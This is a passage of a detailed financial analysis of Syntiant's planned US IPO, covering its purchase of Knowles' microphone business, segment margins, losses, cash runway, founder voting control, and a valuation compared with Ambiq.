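Blackwood argues that selling the microphone, the NDP and the trained network as a set can make it easier for device makers to fit them together, and that this may matter more to some customers than a chip's peak speed. The purchase also gave Syntiant access to big electronics companies. Quartr reports that ten customers accounted for 72% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Nearly all revenue comes from sensors, so most of those customers probably came from Knowles.

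The StepX Neo phone is an example of a customer using both. Most of the other examples are demonstrations Syntiant has built for customers, not orders from them. At a trade show in January 2026, Syntiant (2026) introduced a reference design for smart glasses, a blueprint that manufacturers can adopt, with an NDP115 and a SiSonic microphone. At the same show, Syntiant (2026) presented a system for cars that uses its vibration sensors and edge AI to pick up spoken commands and sirens outside the vehicle. The Next Web's *Syntiant files for a US IPO, betting public markets want edge AI* points out that Syntiant has named few of its customers publicly, so there may be other products on sale that use both.

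The revenue figures are a better test, and so far they don't support Syntiant's case. Sensors brought in $263.9 million of the company's $271.8 million in 2025, leaving $7.9 million for processors, software and everything else. Total revenue in 2024 was $13.6 million. That may include the last five days of December, when Syntiant already owned the microphone business, but at the business's average rate those days would add only about $3.7 million. Sales of everything other than sensors therefore seem to have fallen in the first full year after the purchase, when they should have started to rise if the theory is right.

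A year is a short time to judge the purchase, because phone and car makers choose parts long before a product ships. A deal won in early 2025 might not have produced much revenue by December. Revenue from everything except sensors was about $2.5 million in the first quarter of 2026, a little above the 2025 quarterly average. Syntiant may also count some combined products as sensors. Still, investors will have to look to future results for evidence that the pair is winning business.

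Nearly every NDP needs a microphone, but most buyers of SiSonic microphones evidently want just the microphone. Syntiant shipped more than a billion sensors in 2025, whereas its AI technology has reached only tens of millions of devices in all its years in business. Its chips had also worked beside microphones for years before it owned a microphone factory, so a partnership with Knowles might have delivered much of the same benefit with less debt and fewer workers to pay.

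A partnership, however, would not have brought in $260 million a year in revenue. With revenue of $13.6 million, Syntiant would have struggled to interest eleven banks in an IPO. Four months after the deal closed, the company quoted Busch on its path to an IPO. Syntiant has not given scale as a reason for the purchase, but it is the only clear benefit so far.

### From chip designer to manufacturer

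Small chip companies usually design their products and pay other firms to make them, so they can order fewer chips if sales fall. A factory owner still has to pay for the building, the machines and most of the staff. Under Knowles, the microphone business's revenue fell by 41% between 2021 and 2023, but its cost of goods sold fell by only about 30%. Syntiant now carries that risk, and depends far more on phone and earbud sales.

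The parts are also very cheap. Dividing 2025 sensor revenue by a billion units gives an average price of at most 26 cents. If the price of each microphone dropped by one cent, Syntiant would lose more than $10 million a year, which is more than its processors and software brought in in 2025. A small improvement in the factories could earn it as much.

Knowles' notice of September 2024 listed tariffs and trade wars among the risks to its business, along with raw material costs and dependence on a few large customers. Syntiant has inherited much of the trade risk because it has factories in China and Malaysia. Many of its microphones presumably go to phone assembly plants in Asia, so an American tariff might hurt it mostly by raising the price of the finished phone.

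The separation from Knowles was also unfinished a year after the closing. Syntiant was renting parts of Knowles' premises, and Knowles' sales to Syntiant came to $17.3 million in 2025. By the end of that year Syntiant had used up $8.7 million of its separation credit, and Knowles now pays only half of any further costs.

If few have left since the purchase, about 1,200 of Syntiant's 1,490 employees came with it. Many of them work in the Malaysian state of Penang, where Syntiant opened a new manufacturing and research campus in January 2026. The campus replaced an older site in the Bayan Lepas industrial zone and more than doubled the company's space there, to about 220,000 square feet, according to Malaysia's national news agency, Bernama. It has room for up to 800 workers. The work done there is MEMS processing, chip preparation, testing and assembly (Evertiq, 2026).

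The campus is also connected to Khazanah's investment. Orissa International's *American Semiconductor Firm Launches USD 15 Million AI Manufacturing and R&D Campus* reports that the campus fulfils a commitment to set up an AI research centre in Malaysia, and that Khazanah's head for the United States attended the opening. The consultancy puts the investment in the campus at $15 million, including the building, equipment and the cost of 800 workers in 2026. Even if all of that went to the workers, it would be less than $19,000 each, so either the campus cost unusually little or the figure is incomplete.

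Syntiant expects the expansion to raise its production capacity to around 1.6 billion units a year, which Orissa International describes as an eventual doubling. But Syntiant's sales fell slightly in the first half of 2026. The extra capacity will pay off only if microphone orders grow or Syntiant uses it to move work out of China for customers worried about trade disputes.

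## Does Syntiant make money?

Syntiant lost $60.9 million in 2025 and another $30.6 million in the first half of 2026. Microphones bring in nearly all of its revenue but earn little per sale. The AI chips and models earn much more per dollar of sales, but Syntiant sells too few of them to cover its costs. The second quarter of 2026 was clearly better than the first, though part of the improvement may not last.

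| Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.6 million | – | – | $25.7 million |
| 2025 | $271.8 million | 19.7% | – | $60.9 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $64.5 million | 16.4% | $11.7 million | $20.9 million |
| First half of 2026 | $131.6 million | 18.1% | – | $30.6 million |

Most of these figures come from Quartr, whose summaries leave out the operating loss, which is the amount by which operating expenses, such as research, sales and administration, exceed gross profit. Blackwood gives operating expenses of $22.3 million for the first quarter of 2026, against a gross profit of $10.6 million.

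Syntiant lost $1.89 for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and 22 cents in 2025, but its total loss more than doubled. The microphone business it bought from Knowles had roughly broken even in its last years there, so it was never likely to pay for Syntiant's research, and the purchase brought new debt. Syntiant's losses since its founding totaled $225.2 million by the end of June 2026, according to Quartr. About two fifths of that came in the eighteen months after the purchase.

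### Growth that came with the purchase

Revenue rose twentyfold between 2024 and 2025, and Stock Analysis shows growth of 1,891.6% for the twelve months to March 2026. Almost all of this growth came from adding Knowles' microphone sales to those of a very small company. If Syntiant had owned the microphone business throughout 2024, its revenue would have been about $283 million that year and would have fallen about 4% in 2025.

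The decline continued in 2026. First-quarter revenue fell by 3%, from $66.6 million to $64.5 million, and first-half revenue fell by 2.5%. Subtracting the first quarter from the first-half total gives $67.1 million for the second quarter, about 2% less than a year earlier. This slow decline is not alarming in itself, since phone sales rise and fall. But the combined business has yet to grow, which a buyer of the shares could miss on reading "up from $13.6 million".

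The fall in gross profit is more worrying. In 2024, under Knowles, the microphone business had a gross profit of $73.6 million, or 27% of its revenue. In 2025 all of Syntiant, including the AI products, had a gross profit of about $53.5 million, even though microphone sales fell only 2%.

Part of the difference may come from accounting. A buyer has to record the finished goods it acquires at close to their selling price, so it makes almost no profit when it sells them. Sellers also stop charging depreciation on a business once it is formally up for sale, which would have helped Knowles' figures in late 2024. Syntiant may also now pay for services that the business used to share with Knowles' other divisions.

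However, the acquired microphone inventory should have affected gross margin for only a few months, because that is how long it takes to sell. Gross margin was even lower in the first half of 2026, at 18.1%, so lower prices or higher production costs seem to be at least part of the problem.

### Three losses for one quarter

Syntiant's operating loss for the first quarter of 2026 was $11.7 million, but news reports gave the quarter's loss as $20.9 million or $26.2 million. All three figures are correct, and they differ in how many costs they include.

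The operating loss covers only the running of the business. The net loss was $9.2 million larger because it also includes interest, tax, and gains or losses on financial items. Interest can explain only a small part of the difference. Syntiant owed $56 million in loans at the end of March, and even at 13%, the rate on its loan from Knowles, three months' interest would be about $1.8 million.

That leaves more than $7 million. One plausible cause is a rise in the recorded value of warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Lenders to young companies often receive warrants, which become more valuable as an IPO approaches. The company may then have to record a loss, although it pays no cash. Foreign taxes or the cost of replacing an old loan could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, the operating loss is a better guide to how the business itself was doing.

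The remaining $5.3 million, which raises the loss from $20.9 million to $26.2 million, is unpaid dividends on preferred shares. Syntiant's board had not declared them, but preferred holders are entitled to dividends before common stockholders, so accounting rules require the company to add them to the loss when calculating its "net loss attributable to common stockholders".

Minority interests, The Next Web's explanation, would probably have moved the figure the other way. If outsiders own part of a subsidiary that loses money, they bear part of its loss, which leaves a smaller share of it for the parent's stockholders.

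The choice of measure affects how fast the loss seems to be growing. Kalita (2026), in *Semiconductor and software company Syntiant Corp files for US IPO*, compared $20.9 million with $14.1 million a year earlier, an increase of 48%. SiliconANGLE (2026) compared $26.2 million with $16.8 million, an increase of 56%. Both comparisons are sound, but Cohen (2026), in *Syntiant Wants to Be the Chip Inside Every AI Agent*, compared $20.9 million with $16.8 million, which mixes the two measures and makes the increase look like only 24%.

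The same problem affects annual figures. Stock Analysis lists a loss of $81.5 million for the twelve months to March 2026, but Syntiant's net loss for that period works out at $67.7 million. The larger figure almost certainly includes preferred dividends.

These dividends nearly doubled from $2.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $5.3 million a year later. Syntiant kept selling preferred shares until March 2026, which would have added to the dividends, but the increase seems large for new shares alone. Preferred shares usually convert into common shares at an IPO, which ends the dividends, so the net loss is the better starting point for forecasting Syntiant's results as a listed company.

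### Which products earn the gross profit?

Syntiant has three business segments: AI, digital sensors and analog sensors. A separate chip converts an analog microphone's signal into bits. Quartr gives each segment's gross margin for the first quarter of 2026, and Blackwood puts sensor revenue at $62.0 million, which leaves $2.5 million from AI.

The split between digital and analog sensors follows from those figures. AI contributed about $1.5 million of gross profit (59.8% of $2.5 million), so the two kinds of sensor together must have contributed the other $9.1 million. If *D* is digital sensor revenue in millions of dollars, then

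0.250*D* − 0.143(62.0 − *D*) = 9.1

and *D* is about 45.7.

| Segment, first quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Gross margin | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $2.5 million | 59.8% | $1.5 million |
| Digital sensors | about $45.7 million | 25.0% | $11.4 million |
| Analog sensors | about $16.3 million | −14.3% | −$2.3 million |
| Total | $64.5 million | 16.4% | $10.6 million |

This calculation assumes that the segment results include all production costs. Companies sometimes leave a few out, such as the gradual write-down of acquired technology. If Syntiant does so, sales were somewhat higher for digital sensors and somewhat lower for analog sensors than the table shows.

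Syntiant earns more gross profit from digital microphones than it does overall, because analog microphones lose a fifth of what the digital ones earn. The company spends about $1.14 making analog microphones for every dollar of them it sells. If it stopped selling analog microphones and all the related costs disappeared, its gross margin would rise from 16% to about 27%.

If Syntiant stopped making analog microphones, many of the factories' costs would remain, and digital microphones would have to cover a larger share of them. An analog microphone that sells for less than its full cost can still be worth making if the price more than covers its materials and the extra labour. Some customers may also want to buy both kinds from one supplier. Still, Syntiant has an obvious reason to raise prices on a product line with a negative gross margin, and if it can't, its customers probably have other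 suppliers.

AI products accounted for 4% of revenue and 14% of gross profit. A dollar of AI sales produces more than twice as much gross profit as a dollar of digital microphone sales, which is why investors care about the AI segment despite its small size.

### Is AI revenue growing?

Renaissance Capital describes AI processors and models as a "smaller but growing portion" of Syntiant's revenue. That portion grew in early 2026 only because 2025 had been so weak.

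It is fairly clear that Syntiant's AI revenue fell in 2025, to $7.9 million. If microphones added about $3.7 million to revenue in the last five days of 2024, AI revenue fell by 20%, from about $9.9 million. If Syntiant recorded no microphone sales in those days, it fell by 42%. A large one-off licence or engineering fee in 2024 could explain some of the fall.

In the first quarter of 2026, AI revenue was about 27% above the quarterly average for 2025, and its share of the total rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. A year at that rate would bring in about $10 million, which is no more than the lowest estimate for 2024. One quarter is also weak evidence of a trend, since a single order could account for the whole increase of about half a million dollars.

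### What would it take to break even?

Suppose that Syntiant tried to eliminate its operating loss through AI sales alone, with operating expenses and sensor profits staying at their first-quarter levels. The AI revenue it would need is

(operating expenses − sensor gross profit) / AI gross margin = (22.3 − 9.1) / 0.598 ≈ 22.1

or about $22 million per quarter. That is nearly nine times the $2.5 million it had. Over a year it comes to about $88 million, compared with $7.9 million in 2025. Syntiant would also still have interest to pay.

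Even this is probably too optimistic, because a company can hardly sell nine times as many chips without spending more. Each new customer needs engineers to fit the chip and its trained network into a product. Syntiant also has to keep designing new chips, since ordinary microcontrollers are catching up with the NDP120. It has also kept buying companies, including two audio businesses, AudioSourceRE and Orosound, in June 2026 (Costelloe, 2026, *Syntiant Broadens AI Reach with 2 Acquisitions*). These acquisitions may bring in AI revenue, but they also add to Syntiant's payroll.

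The chipmaker Ambiq gives an idea of the likely costs. Its sales in the second quarter of 2026 were $33.9 million, up 90% from a year earlier and one and a half times what Syntiant's AI business would need. Yet Ambiq's accumulated deficit grew by $17.3 million in the first half of the year (Ambiq Micro, 2026). Adding that increase to its $26.2 million gross profit for the half shows that Ambiq spent roughly $22 million per quarter on research, sales and administration.

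Syntiant's operating expenses are about the same as Ambiq's, but they also cover a microphone business with factories in two countries. If Syntiant's AI business grew to Ambiq's size, it would probably need most of that money.

Syntiant's AI margin might fall too. Customers who order millions of chips expect a discount, and a few software licences that cost almost nothing to supply can make a small segment's margin look high. At Ambiq's gross margin of 45%, Syntiant would need about $29 million of AI revenue per quarter, nearly twelve times its first-quarter level, even if its operating expenses didn't rise.

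Microphones may be an easier way for Syntiant to become profitable than AI. If it raised its sensor margin to the 27% that Knowles had in 2024, it would gain about $7.8 million per quarter, or two thirds of the operating loss. To gain as much from AI, it would need about six times its first-quarter AI sales.

Selling more microphones would also raise profit by more than the 25% margin on digital ones implies, because the factories' fixed costs would hardly rise. When the business shrank under Knowles between 2021 and 2023, each dollar of lost revenue reduced production costs by only 46 cents, so gross profit fell by 54 cents. If growth had the same effect in reverse, Syntiant could cover its operating loss with about $22 million more in microphone sales per quarter, an increase of 35%. Sales would then still be well below their 2021 level, but so far they have been falling under Syntiant.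 The estimate is rough, because some of the lost revenue must have come from price cuts, which don't reduce costs.

Syntiant's results over the next year or two will depend mostly on the price and production cost of microphones, although it presents itself to investors as an AI company. Even if AI sales tripled, they would cover only about 25% of the first-quarter operating loss.

### A few large customers

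One customer accounted for about $19 million, or 30%, of Syntiant's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. That is more than all the customers outside the top ten combined, and nearly eight times Syntiant's AI revenue. The top ten customers accounted for 74% of revenue, the same share as in 2025. Their share for the first half was 72%, too small a drop to count as diversification.

A customer that large can ask for lower prices. A 10% price cut for it alone would cost Syntiant $1.9 million per quarter, nearly a fifth of its gross profit. Losing the customer would cost Syntiant about $10.4 million of gross profit per quarter, almost all that it had, if profit fell by 54 cents per dollar of lost revenue, as it did under Knowles. Closing production lines could reduce the loss, but that takes time and costs money.

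According to Quartr, customers build Syntiant's products into their designs, which makes it costly to switch suppliers. That is believable for the AI chips, since a customer has to adapt and test its neural networks for a particular chip. It is less convincing for microphones, because phone makers like to have more than one approved supplier for a standard part and can shift orders between them with each new model. Knowles lost 41% of its consumer microphone revenue in two years, even though customers built its microphones into their designs too. If switching were costly, Syntiant should also be able to sell its analog microphones for more than they cost to make, but it doesn't.

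Makers of phone parts commonly rely on a few customers, because a few companies sell most phones. This reliance would matter less if Syntiant had higher margins or more cash.

### The second quarter, and the cash

Syntiant's results improved between April and June. Subtracting the first quarter from the first half gives the following changes:

- Revenue rose from $64.5 million to $67.1 million.
- Gross profit rose from $10.6 million to about $13.2 million, and gross margin from 16.4% to about 19.7%.
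- The net loss fell from $20.9 million to $9.7 million.

The growth in Syntiant's accumulated deficit over the quarter, from $215.5 million to $225.2 million, confirms the last figure.

Higher gross profit explains only $2.6 million of the $11.2 million improvement in the net loss. The rest must have come from lower operating expenses or from financial items. If operating expenses had stayed at $22.3 million, the operating loss would have been about $9.1 million, leaving $0.6 million of the net loss for interest, tax and everything else. That is less than the likely interest bill, so Syntiant either spent less on operations or had a financial gain. In either case, most of the first quarter's $9.2 million gap between operating loss and net loss did not recur. The business probably improved much less than the halving of the net loss suggests, and gross margin only returned to its 2025 average.

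The first half of 2026 as a whole looks worse when measured by adjusted EBITDA. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (the gradual write-down of assets such as patents). Companies "adjust" it by leaving out other costs they choose, typically employees' pay in shares and one-off expenses. By this measure, Syntiant lost $14.4 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $15.8 million in all of 2025. It was losing money almost twice as fast as in 2025, even with the costs it considers unusual left out. Lower gross profit accounts for a little under half of the deterioration, and higher spending probably accounts for most of the rest.

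Syntiant had $42.7 million in cash at the end of March, enough to cover operating losses at the first-quarter rate for about eleven months. The cash would probably last longer, since some operating expenses, such as depreciation, don't use it up. An estimate based on first-half adjusted EBITDA and interest of $1.8 million per quarter gives about fourteen months. But that estimate leaves out spending on machinery, and Syntiant was expanding its factory in Penang at the time.

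By these estimates, Syntiant would run out of cash between early and mid-2027 unless it cut its losses further or raised more money. The March balance already included any money it had received from selling preferred shares by then. Syntiant could sell more preferred shares or borrow again, so it doesn't depend entirely on an IPO, but it can't wait indefinitely for a better market.

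## What would buyers of the shares get, and at what price?

Syntiant will probably need new money by mid-2027, and an IPO would raise it. Buyers would get little influence over how the founders spend that money. Syntiant has not named a price, and the company could be worth from about $100 million to $1.6 billion, depending on whether investors value it as a microphone maker or an AI chip company.

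### One vote for buyers, ten for founders

Syntiant plans to sell Class A shares, which have one vote each. Its founders and their trusts will hold Class B shares, which have ten votes each. SiliconANGLE reported from the filing that this lets the founders keep a majority of the votes after the IPO, even if they own a small part of the company.

Suppose there are 100 million shares after the IPO and the founders own 15 million of them, all Class B. (These numbers are invented for the example.) The founders then have 150 million votes and everyone else has 85 million, so 15% of the shares carry 64% of the votes. In general, if the founders own a fraction *f* of all the shares, their fraction of the votes is

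10*f* / (1 + 9*f*)

which passes one half when *f* passes 1/11, or about 9.1%. In the example, Syntiant could issue another 65 million Class A shares, to raise money or pay for acquisitions, before the founders' votes fell to half. The founders have this majority only as a group, though, so a falling-out among them could give other shareholders the deciding votes.

Early investors would lose some power too. Venture investors can usually veto major decisions through their preferred shares, but they lose that veto when the shares convert to common stock at the IPO. In Cooley's template for a dual-class company, all existing common stock becomes Class A, with one vote per share, and only selected holders then exchange theirs for Class B, with ten. If Syntiant does something similar, Intel and Microsoft will have one vote per share, like the public.

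Supporters of unequal voting argue that founders know the business best and need protection from shareholders who want quick results. This argument has some merit for Syntiant, since a chip it designs now may earn little for years. The company could probably reduce its losses faster by shrinking its AI research and running the microphone factories to generate cash, and ordinary shareholders might elect directors who promised to do that. Founder control also stops a larger company from buying Syntiant cheaply after a bad quarter.

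Critics answer that people who control a company without owning much of it have less reason to be careful. If Syntiant wasted $100 million on an acquisition, the founders in the example would bear $15 million of the loss. The other shareholders would bear $85 million but could not replace the management. The founders might also reject a takeover offer that the other shareholders wanted to accept. Some companies limit the problem with a "sunset" clause, which gives every share one vote after a set number of years. It is unclear whether Syntiant's plan includes one.

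The critics of unequal voting have the better case. Syntiant's most important decision over the next few years is how to divide its money between microphones, AI research and acquisitions. The founders' largest such decision so far, the Knowles purchase, has brought scale but no visible growth in AI sales. An investor who trusts Busch's plan gives up little by having one vote per share, but anyone who mainly wants the microphone business should pay less for shares that give them no say in what happens to it. This kind of company doesn't need unequal voting either, since Ambiq has only one class of common stock.

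### Intel, Microsoft and Knowles

Intel, Microsoft and Knowles each own at least 5% of Syntiant, according to SiliconANGLE. The Next Web also lists the Amazon Alexa Fund, Bosch Ventures and Applied Ventures among the backers. Microsoft led a $35 million funding round in 2020. In all, Syntiant has raised $311 million from investors.

Past investments in Syntiant by large technology companies are only weak evidence that its shares will be a good investment now. Intel and Microsoft can afford to lose what they put in, and companies like these often invest partly to follow how a technology develops.

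Knowles, which used to own the microphone business, is now a large shareholder in Syntiant and a lender to it. As of the end of 2025, it was also Syntiant's landlord and supplier. Quartr lists Jeffrey Niew, Knowles' chief executive, and Anthony Lin as Syntiant directors. Intel Capital, Intel's investment arm, names Lin as the lead on its Syntiant investment.

Knowles took $80 million of its payment in preferred shares. If Syntiant's $646.4 million valuation in December 2024 included those shares, Knowles owned about 12% of the company at the time. A stake that size gives Knowles much more to gain from a high share price than from the repayment of a $6 million loan. Even so, Niew has a conflict of interest when Syntiant's board discusses the loan, the leases or the supply contract, and buyers should check that he doesn't vote on them.

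Knowles' stake could also lower the share price later. Existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for about six months after an IPO. Knowles would have a reason to sell when that period ends, because it wanted to leave the consumer microphone business. Its stake was worth $77.2 million when the deal closed, which would be a lot of extra stock for sale if the IPO raised only $100 million.

### Where the money would go

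In its July filing, Syntiant planned to use the money from the share sale for general corporate purposes, including working capital (the cash a business needs for day-to-day operations), research, administration and equipment. It said it might also repay debt or buy other businesses. The later version lists repayment of the 2024 Seller Note first, followed by working capital, research, general purposes and possible acquisitions. It mentions no agreement to buy a particular company. Both versions give management broad discretion over how to spend the money.

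On 31 March 2026 Syntiant owed $50.0 million in senior secured term loans and $6.0 million in secured subordinated loans from Knowles, according to Blackwood. Because the loans are secured, the lenders can claim pledged assets if Syntiant fails to pay. Knowles's loans are subordinated, so it is repaid only after the senior lenders, and shareholders come after both. Syntiant had $42.7 million in cash, $13.3 million less than it owed on these loans. Freedom Broker's *chipmaker Syntiant goes public* (2026) puts its debt at about 23% of its assets, which isn't alarming for a profitable company but is less comfortable for one that loses money.

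Repaying Knowles makes sense because the note has a high interest rate of 13%, which costs about $780,000 a year. Repayment would use only a small part of the proceeds.

If Syntiant raised $100 million in the IPO and paid its banks about 6% of that, as Ambiq did in each of its later share sales, it would have about $88 million left after paying those fees and repaying the Knowles note. Syntiant has been using roughly $36 million a year, judging by its adjusted EBITDA and likely interest, so that money would last nearly two and a half years. If Syntiant also repaid the senior loans, the money would last about one year.

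A $300 million IPO would leave about $276 million, enough to cover more than seven years of such losses. Syntiant would have little reason to raise that much without plans for most of it, so an IPO of that size would suggest more acquisitions, a larger factory or much higher spending on AI. The planned voting structure would let the founders decide among these.

### The last private price

Investors valued Syntiant at $646.4 million in its December 2024 funding round, the same month it bought the microphone business. That is about 2.4 times its revenue of $270 million for the twelve months to March 2026. It is about 48 times Syntiant's 2024 revenue of $13.6 million, but that ratio is misleading because the valuation presumably took the purchase into account.

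The figure is nearly two years old, but Syntiant kept selling preferred shares, called Series D-1, until March 2026. Shares in the same series usually sell at the same price. If these did, some investors still paid the old price after seeing at least part of Syntiant's weak 2025, although they may have agreed to do so in advance.

Private valuations also tend to be too high. A private valuation is usually the price of the newest preferred share multiplied by the total number of shares, as if all the shares were worth the same. Preferred shares are worth more than common shares because their owners normally get their money back first if someone buys the company for a low price. Buyers in the IPO would get common stock, without that protection.

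Syntiant's preferred shares also earn dividends, which came to about $16.5 million between January 2025 and March 2026. The terms of the shares determine whether these dividends lapse at the IPO, become payable in cash or convert into more common shares. Issuing more shares would give new buyers a slightly smaller stake in the company.

### Two guesses at the size of the IPO

Renaissance Capital still showed its $300 million estimate in October. Freedom Broker, a broker in Kazakhstan, cited preliminary estimates of about $100 million but used the phrase "hundreds of millions" in the heading.

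Both are outsiders' guesses at how much stock Syntiant will sell. An investor can't work out the company's value from them without knowing what fraction of the company is for sale. Ambiq sold roughly a fifth of its shares in its IPO. If Syntiant did the same, a $300 million IPO would value it at $1.5 billion and a $100 million IPO at $500 million, including the cash raised. The December 2024 valuation is much closer to $500 million.

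A price per share, when Syntiant names one, won't settle the question either, because companies can combine or split their shares before an IPO to reach a price they like. A month before its IPO, Ambiq had 341 million preferred shares outstanding. Those shares became common stock, and by the end of 2025 the company had only 18.3 million shares in total. With 341 million shares, its IPO price of $24 would have implied a much higher value for the company.

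### What investors pay for Ambiq

Ambiq is the most useful comparison for the AI side of Syntiant because it also sells low-power chips for always-on devices and has a public share price. The table uses figures from Ambiq's quarterly report to the SEC, *Form 10-Q* (2026), and its share price of $44.06 on 16 November, from *Ambiq Micro (NYSE:AMBQ) CEO Sells $2,572,749.53 in Stock* (Hupp, 2026).

| | Syntiant | Ambiq |
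|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $131.6 million | $59.0 million |
| Change from a year earlier | −2.5% | +75% |
| Gross margin | 18.1% | 44.4% |
| Gross profit | $23.8 million | $26.2 million |
| Net loss | $30.6 million | $17.3 million |
| Cash minus loans | −$13.3 million (March) | $366.8 million (June) |
| Value of all shares | $646.4 million (December 2024) | $1.07 billion (November 2026) |

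Ambiq earned slightly more gross profit than Syntiant on less than half the revenue. It has no factories, and it has no large microphone business to lower its average margin. It depends even more than Syntiant on a few customers, with three accounting for 77.5% of its second-quarter sales. Investors evidently accept that risk when sales are growing quickly.

Ambiq listed in July 2025, and analysts expected its third-quarter sales that year to be 12.4% lower than a year earlier, according to Mahesh (2025), in *Ambiq Micro faces revenue drop in 2025, analysts see rebound from 2026*. At $24 a share, the company was worth about $440 million, or six times its 2025 sales of $72.5 million. So investors have paid a fairly high price for a low-power chip company with falling sales, which is encouraging for Syntiant.

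Ambiq's sales rebounded well past their old level. Kearing (2026), in *Ambiq Micro (NYSE:AMBQ) Shares Gap Up After Strong Earnings*, reports that third-quarter sales in 2026 rose 110% to $38.1 million and that Ambiq expected about $140 million for the full year. Ambiq (2026) attributed its second-quarter growth to demand for edge AI. If that demand is broad, it should increase sales of Syntiant's chips too. But in the first quarter, when Ambiq's sales rose by 59%, Syntiant's AI segment brought in only $2.5 million, so some of the spending on edge AI is evidently going to Syntiant's competitors.

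Ambiq also used its higher share price to raise more money. It sold shares at $31 in January 2026 and at $78 in June, raising $243 million after costs, two and a half times the $96 million it had raised in its IPO. A company can therefore start with a small IPO and raise more once it has better results. This might suit Syntiant if its results improve.

Buyers of Ambiq have had very different results depending on when they bought. Someone who paid $24 in the IPO had gained 84% by 16 November, while someone who paid $78 in June had lost 44%, even though Ambiq's sales rose by another 12% from the second quarter to the third. Over the previous year, the price ranged from $22.12, below the IPO price, to $91.61. Analysts' price targets also varied widely. In early November, UBS set a target of $50, Needham $65 and Stifel $70, while the investment bank Jefferies had set one of $90 a month earlier.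 (UBS, Needham and Stifel are all bookrunners for Syntiant's IPO.) Since analysts disagreed this much about a simpler company with a daily market price, any single estimate of Syntiant's value deserves little confidence.

### Microphone maker, AI chip company or both?

A common way to value a company that makes no profit is to divide a similar company's market value by its yearly revenue, then multiply the unprofitable company's yearly revenue by that ratio. The result depends heavily on which company is used for comparison.

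The best available guide to the microphone business's value is the price Syntiant paid for it. The price given in the S-1 was 0.42 times the business's 2024 revenue. The announced price was 0.59 times its 2023 revenue, according to figures from Latham & Watkins (2024), which advised Syntiant on the purchase.

The ratio for AI chips comes from Ambiq. An investor who bought all of Ambiq for $1.07 billion would also get its $367 million in cash. Subtracting that cash leaves about $700 million for the business itself, or 5.9 times its sales of $118 million in the twelve months to September.

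The table applies these ratios to Syntiant's 2025 revenue of $263.9 million from sensors and $7.9 million from everything else. It then subtracts the $13.3 million by which Syntiant's debts exceeded its cash.

| Syntiant valued as | Calculation | Value of all shares before an IPO |
|---|---|---|
| A microphone maker | All revenue × 0.42 to 0.59 | About $100–145 million |
| An AI chip company | All revenue × 5.9 | About $1.6 billion |
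| Both | Sensors × 0.42 to 0.59, plus AI × 5.9 | About $145–190 million |

The $1.6 billion figure is not realistic, because it depends on valuing a 26-cent microphone like a fast-growing AI chip. Investors could still overvalue the company by a smaller amount if they see "physical AI" in the description and $270 million in revenue, but don't notice that 97% of the revenue comes from sensors.

Valuing the two businesses separately is the most sensible of the three methods, but its result is probably too low. Knowles was keen to sell, so the price it accepted is a poor guide to what the sensor business could be worth in better condition. Regaining the sensor margin that Knowles had in 2024 would add about $31 million a year in profit. At ten times earnings, that extra profit would add roughly $310 million to the company's value, far more than the whole AI business is worth at Ambiq's ratio.

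The AI part of the estimate could be too high or too low. Ambiq's ratio may be too high for Syntiant, because Syntiant's AI revenue seems to have fallen in 2025 while Ambiq's was about to double. But $7.9 million in yearly revenue may understate the value of Syntiant's chip designs, software and engineers. A larger chip company might pay much more for them, though it would need the founders' consent.

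Comparing gross profit instead of revenue gives a much higher value. Syntiant's first-half gross profit was about 91% of Ambiq's. If investors paid as much for each dollar of it as they do for Ambiq's, Syntiant's shares would be worth about $620 million, close to the December 2024 valuation. This method usefully gives less weight to low-margin microphone sales. But investors would almost certainly pay less for Syntiant's gross profit, which has been shrinking, than for Ambiq's, which grew by 68% in a year.

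### What $646.4 million would require

If the microphone business is valued at the same multiple of revenue that Syntiant originally agreed to pay for it, the AI business would have to be worth about $505 million, or 64 times its 2025 revenue, to justify the last private valuation. At Ambiq's ratio of 5.9, the AI business would need about $85 million a year in revenue to be worth that much, nearly eleven times what it had. That is coincidentally close to the $88 million that would eliminate Syntiant's operating loss if its spending stayed level. An investor who buys at the last private valuation and expects no improvement in the microphone business is therefore already paying for roughly the growth that would bring the company to break-even.

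Syntiant's AI revenue would have to grow by about 61% a year to reach $85 million by 2030. Syntiant forecasts that the market for physical AI will grow from about $7 billion in 2025 to $22 billion in 2030, according to Freedom Broker, so its share would have to rise from 0.1% to 0.4%. That share is small, but reaching it also depends on what Ambiq, Qualcomm and ST do in the meantime.

The valuation also affects how large the IPO can be. If investors valued Syntiant at $646.4 million before the new money, a $100 million IPO would give the buyers 13% of the company and a $300 million IPO would give them 32%. At about $165 million, the middle of the estimate that values the two businesses separately, the same two IPOs would give them 38% and 65%.

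If the founders owned 15% of Syntiant before the IPO, the company could sell new investors a stake of up to about 39% and the founders would still have a majority of the votes. A $300 million IPO would fit within that limit at the old valuation but far exceed it at the lower one. If investors value Syntiant mainly for its microphones, the founders therefore have a reason to settle for a smaller IPO or to wait.

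## How large was the 2026 run of AI listings?

Syntiant filed in a record year for US IPOs. By 19 November 2026, companies had raised about $223 billion on the two main American exchanges, but SpaceX and Anthropic accounted for about 70% of that. Only 106 companies had listed, fewer than in 2017, an unremarkable year. A $300 million IPO by Syntiant would equal about 0.13% of the total raised.

### What the $260 billion counts

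In a Reuters report on Syntiant's filing, Kalita cited a J.P. Morgan forecast of more than $260 billion in "equity issuance" in 2026. That term can mean IPOs alone or all sales of new shares, including those by companies already listed. The forecast comes from a 12 June note by Gupta and Yoder, strategists who advise the bank's wealthy clients.

The note's figure almost certainly refers to US IPOs. Right after giving it, the note calls 2021 "the last time we saw IPO issuance of this volume". The copy of the note on a sister site, Chase's *The IPO wave is historic. So is today's market* (2026), has a chart of yearly US IPOs beside this passage, with a forecast in the caption that 2026 will come in near the 2021 level. The total for all share sales would be much larger. In J.P. Morgan's *What's next for tech equity capital markets* (2026), a podcast recorded on 28 August, the banker Eddie Byun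 puts US sales of shares and convertible bonds at $458 billion in 2021 and $430 billion so far in 2026.

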